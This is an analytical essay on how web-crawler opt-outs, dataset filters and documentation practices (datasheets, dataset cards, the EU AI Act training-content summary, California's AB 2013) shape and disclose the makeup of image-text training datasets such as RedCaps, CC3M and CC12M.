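Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, measured how quickly sites were closing to AI crawlers. They examined 14,000 web domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three text datasets drawn from Common Crawl, and tracked changes to each site's rules since 2016 using archived copies. They counted a site as restricted if it fully banned at least one of the crawlers used by a group of AI companies and web archives.

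Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the restricted share of all the text rose from about 1% to 5–7%. For the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% within a year. Terms of service restricted much more, about 45% of C4, though crawlers mostly ignore them.

A developer who respects robots.txt would lose only part of these totals, because some sites ban only certain crawlers. Among the largest sites in C4, bans on OpenAI's crawlers covered 25.9% of the text, and bans on Common Crawl's covered 13.3%.

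The bans also differ by type of site. On the largest news sites, the restricted share of text rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year. Forums and social media also restricted crawling faster than most sites. Longpre and colleagues therefore expect crawls that respect robots.txt to contain less from these sources and more from shops and organisations' websites. If a crawl had equal amounts of news and shop content and lost 45% of the news but only 5% of the shop content, news would fall from 50% to 37% of the total.

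The research covered text, but the same bans would also keep out the images on those pages. News sites supply many pictures of public events, and forums supply the pets, meals and cluttered rooms that made RedCaps useful. A larger share of shop pages would mean more products on plain backgrounds, which are already common in DataComp. Leaving out watermarked images would instead remove many stock photos, which CLIP filters tend to keep, and leaving out files with copyright metadata would probably remove more professional photographs than snapshots.

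One reply is that developers need a photographer's consent even if a refusal leaves the dataset less varied. Lee and colleagues go further and recommend that developers use only what people have agreed to share, because many owners don't know about scraping and so can't opt out of it. Hong and colleagues point out that people who want to opt out must search billions of image-text pairs for their own data. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, a member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

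This is a good argument against ignoring refusals, but the available signals don't reliably show who has refused. The people who run a website often don't own the pictures on it. Reddit blocks crawlers without asking the user who posted the northern cardinal photo, who may not mind, and sites that don't block crawlers haven't asked their users either. Requiring each owner's agreement would solve this but introduce another selection bias, towards people who hear about the scheme and have time to join.

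Developers can respect opt-outs and still try to restore a dataset's mix of images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose makers store the images themselves, so it doesn't depend on outside links. When they have to remove an image, they replace it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million public-domain images. This should keep the mix fairly stable if the reserve has a close match, which is more likely for a landscape than for a recent news event or the inside of someone's home.

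## What dataset documents and disclosure rules say about sources

Measuring how a dataset affects a model takes experiments that few users can afford. Most rely on what its makers wrote about it. The best-known format for this is the datasheet, a structured set of answers about how people made a dataset and what others should use it for. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics and recommended uses. Several of their questions concern source and sampling:

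- From what larger set does the dataset come, does it represent that set, and how did the makers check?
- What was the sampling strategy, including any sampling probabilities?
- How and when did the makers collect the data?
- What did they remove or change, and did they keep the raw data?
- Could the composition or collection of the data affect future uses?

A full answer to the second question would give the probability that each kind of example is kept, which users need to correct selection bias by reweighting. The first question is less useful because it compares a dataset only with the set it came from. A representative sample of Reddit could still represent a hospital's camera images poorly. The form has a question about the dataset's purpose, but none about which population the data should represent.

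Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two technology companies and reworded them to discourage yes/no answers. Teams tended to avoid a separate section on legal and ethical matters, so the researchers spread its questions through the datasheet. They warn that dataset creators can't foresee every use, and that a datasheet doesn't verify a dataset's contents.

### The RedCaps datasheet

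Desai and colleagues answered over 50 questions about RedCaps, and their answers about its source are unusually specific. They describe the dataset as a small sample of Reddit, drawn from communities they picked by hand for their good photographs and descriptive captions. They name politics, religion, science and memes among the topics they left out, and conclude that the data do "not fully represent Reddit". The appendix lists all 350 subreddits with their sizes.

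The RedCaps datasheet gives much weaker answers about consequences. It says the effect of the dataset's composition on future uses is "very difficult to anticipate." It adds that Reddit's user demographics might have a subtle influence, and that the dataset deliberately excludes communities devoted to pictures of people.

Yet the same paper had already measured one effect, the RedCaps model's weakness at recognising scenes, which the datasheet could have mentioned. The datasheet rules out some uses, including face recognition, guessing people's ethnicity, decisions about mortgages or jobs, and all commercial products. None of these limits concerns subjects that the dataset covers poorly.

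The paper also gives totals for its last three filters, which detect faces, nudity and offensive words. It doesn't break these losses down by community or report how many posts the earlier rules on votes and adult content removed.

### How completely people fill in dataset cards

Most datasets have shorter documentation. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, suggests standard headings for a dataset card, the page that describes each dataset. Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined 7,433 cards. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had text under every suggested heading, compared with only 7.9% of those with no downloads, so a typical user sees better documentation than most datasets have.

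*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 dataset cards more closely. The section describing the dataset had at least some of the expected content in 68% of cards, and the section on how its files are organised did in 67%. This fell to 17% for the section on the dataset's creation and 9% for the section on considerations for use. Only 18% of the cards documented the source of the data. Anyone who opens the files can describe their structure, but the person uploading them may not know where the data came from.

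A card can be complete without being informative, since an entry like "very difficult to anticipate" would count as text under a heading. Entries can also be wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, the research group behind *Consent in Crisis*, audited the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets and found omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50% on popular hosting sites.

In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues propose a set of analyses that could improve the content of dataset documentation, and try it on LAION-400M. The analyses cover the web domains the data came from, because these give clues about language, culture and the amount of machine-generated text. The paper also cites research in which practitioners struggled to understand why documentation was needed and what to document.

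### Two Google datasets and the same questions

The papers on Conceptual Captions (CC3M) and Conceptual 12M (CC12M) describe their filters better than their sources, and neither paper lists the web pages its images came from. For CC3M, Sharma et al. published the share of candidates that each main filter removed. The RedCaps datasheet gives less detail about its early steps.

Each image-text pair in RedCaps comes with its subreddit, a link to the post and the caption as the user wrote it, so anyone can count how many pairs came from each subreddit. The collection code is also public.

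### Which effects could a reader have predicted?

The table compares effects that researchers have measured with what the datasets' documents revealed. The last column is a judgement.

| Effect | Measured by | What the documents revealed | Predictable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RedCaps models do well on pets and food | Desai and colleagues | Every community and its size | Yes |
| RedCaps models do worse than CC3M models on scenes | Desai and colleagues | The same list, which includes many communities for landscapes, buildings and rooms | Hardly |
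| A small CLIP model trained on RedCaps classifies medical scans no better than chance | Desai, Nickel and colleagues | No community for medical images | Yes |
| A RedCaps model calls an animal "my little guy" | Desai and colleagues | The paper, but not the datasheet, links such nouns to pets | From the paper |
| A CC3M model can't name makes of car or countries | Desai and colleagues | Rules that replace names and delete many places | Yes |
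| "Mangosteen" never occurs in CC3M | Changpinyo and colleagues | The cut-off for rare concepts and a few examples | That rare things would go, but not which |
| CC3M shows far more men than women | Garcia and colleagues | No count of people | No |
| 48% of the images that could be placed in CC12M, DataComp and LAION are from three rich countries | Basu and colleagues | English captions, but no count by country | The direction, but not the size |
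| A CLIP filter drops captions with LGBTQ+ words more often than those with other identity words | Hong and colleagues | A general warning from LAION's makers about CLIP's biases | Only that some bias was likely |

Readers of the dataset documents could have predicted several effects of subject matter and of explicit rules for rewriting text. They had much less information about people and countries, because the datasets' makers hadn't counted them.

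Even good documentation can give a wrong impression of what models will learn from a dataset. RedCaps models did worse on scenes than the number of scenery communities in the dataset might suggest, and they could rarely name cars, even though the captions kept the names.

The "yes" entries are also generous, because predictions look easier once the results are known. A fairer test would be to give the documents to developers who hadn't seen the results, ask them to rank the datasets for each task, and compare their rankings with how models trained on those datasets perform. It would also show which parts of a document help.

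### What the documents should add

The most useful addition would be the share of each kind of data that each filter keeps. An overall share shows how strict a filter is but not whose pictures it removes. Hong and colleagues had to audit DataComp's CLIP filter to learn how strongly it favoured English captions. Developers could easily count captions by language before and after filtering. Shares for groups of people are harder to calculate, because someone must first infer who appears in each picture. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that dataset makers often lack this information, partly for privacy reasons.

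Dataset documents should also state the population the data are meant to represent. RedCaps acknowledges that its data don't fully represent Reddit, but few users want to model Reddit itself. If the stated target were "objects in homes worldwide," readers could see that posts from mostly English-speaking hobbyists don't represent that target well. Makers of general-purpose datasets may have no single target, but they could name a few likely uses and check how well the data suit each.

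Reporting results by source would show some effects that a list of sources can't. The RedCaps team could have copied its scores for pets and scenes into the datasheet. Training another model without r/pics, the largest community, would show what that source contributes, but doing this for each of the 350 communities would be expensive. A few runs that leave out broad groups, such as all pets or all food, would be more practical.

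### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that sell or release general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement has applied to new models, including open-source ones, since 2 August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

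One stated aim of the form is to help companies that build on a model assess how diverse its training data were, but it does this only partly. A company reports the number of images in one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 million to 1 billion, so CC3M and LAION-400M would fall in the same range. The Commission doesn't require companies to disclose the exact mix of sources, which it treats as commercially sensitive. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises this choice. The group had proposed precise figures for size and composition.

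The form requires a company to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for a modality, such as images. For data it crawled itself, the company must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by the amount of content taken from them. Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Companies don't have to list domains for Common Crawl or other ready-made public collections.

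The form also leaves out much of what happens to data after collection. If a company uses only part of a large public dataset, it must describe its "general approach" to selecting that part. But the section on data processing covers opt-outs and illegal content, and explicitly excludes selection meant to improve a model's capabilities. The section on synthetic data excludes image captions written by another model, so a company could replace every caption in its dataset without reporting it there.

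### Applying the rule to CC12M

A company that trained on CC12M would often not have to name it. If the company also trained on LAION-400M, CC12M's 12.4 million pairs would make up 2.9% of the images, just under the disclosure threshold. They would make up 0.2% if it used LAION-5B instead.

The form counts a dataset as public only if a third party compiled it, so CC12M would not count as public for Google, which collected it. If Google trained a new model on CC12M alone, it would presumably have to list the top 10% of domains. The images come from more than 100,000 domains, so the list would have at least 10,000 names.

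CC12M's makers didn't publish how many pairs each domain supplied. Suppose the largest of 100,000 domains supplied twice as many as the second, three times as many as the third, and so on. The 10,000 listed domains would then cover 81% of the pairs, and the other 90,000 would supply about 26 pairs each on average. A small company's list of 1,000 would cover 62%. The real list of 10,000 would probably cover more than 81%, because many of CC12M's domains supplied ten pairs or fewer, while the smallest domain in this example supplies about ten.

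The wording is open to some dispute, and MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the rule's scope. The plainer reading of "top 10%" is a tenth of all the domains. It could also mean the largest domains that together supply a tenth of the content, in which case naming two domains would be enough in this example.

The rule doesn't require the amount of data from each domain, so even a list of 10,000 names would omit the most important information for predicting a model's behaviour. A stock-photo agency would appear on the list in the same way whether it supplied 1% of the pairs or 30%. Domain names are also too coarse for some sites. RedCaps takes its images from three hosts, Reddit, Imgur and Flickr, and a list of those hosts wouldn't show whether the pictures came from r/cats or r/guns.

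### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size and when the data were collected. Developers must also disclose whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. This comes closer to requiring disclosure of filters than the EU form does. But the law sets no standard form and doesn't require a list of domains, so a developer can meet much of it with general descriptions.

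### What companies have published in Europe

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for EU summaries of training content in January 2026. They found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes short passages about training data that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published elsewhere, with far less detail than the EU summary form requires.

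Blankvoort and colleagues scored each document on 242 points. The document for the Swiss-built Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4's document got 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data with a general statement that it follows the laws on personal information. Microsoft may not have meant this document as its official summary.

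More companies published summaries as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the AI Office's powers began. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tally by the same research project, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. It also reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

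In the tally, most large developers got a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. Midjourney, whose models generate images and video, got a D and a D+. Smaller or publicly funded projects got most of the top grades.

These grades measure how well a company filled in the form, so a high grade doesn't mean a reader learns much about the data. Bria AI scored well with a model trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little information.

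The public summaries fail most clearly on the domain list. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl without saying which version, so outsiders couldn't look up the pages in its archive.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) also does not name the sites that supplied the model's images and captions. In the field for domain names, it lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". It does disclose that the model trained on more than a billion images and that the crawled material included alt-text and captions.

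OpenAI's answer about public datasets is also hard to reconcile with the 3% rule. The company ticks the box for images and mentions "image-text datasets", but the only large dataset it names is Common Crawl, and only for text. If every public image dataset was too small to require naming, each supplied at most 3% of the public images, so there must have been at least 34 of them. There may have been that many, or the list may be incomplete.

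### Objections to disclosure

One objection is that documentation takes too much work. Gebru and colleagues concede that datasheets always take time, and suggest that makers will write them only if the work fits their existing routines. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that well-funded laboratories should be able to produce a summary too. The good grades of small projects support this, though some of them have simpler data to describe. Recording keep rates during filtering would add little work, but reconstructing them years later could be impossible, especially if the team had deleted the rejected pairs.

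Trade secrecy is a stronger objection. A good filter can improve a model without any new data, so a company has a reason to hide how its filter works. But it could publish the share of data the filter keeps from broad groups, such as languages and types of site, without releasing the filter. Google published the pass rates of CC3M's main filters in 2018. Companies may also worry about publishing domain lists because website owners could use them to identify companies to sue. That worry can hardly justify an exception to the EU rule, since one of the rule's purposes is to help people enforce their rights.

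Others doubt that anyone will use these documents. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares them to nutrition labels and argues that current policies take too little account of research on what makes disclosure effective. Few chatbot users will read a list of 10,000 domains, but researchers could count the stock-photo agencies or African news sites on it and publish the results, provided the list also gave the amount taken from each. A developer choosing between two datasets needs something shorter, such as a table of keep rates and test scores by subject.
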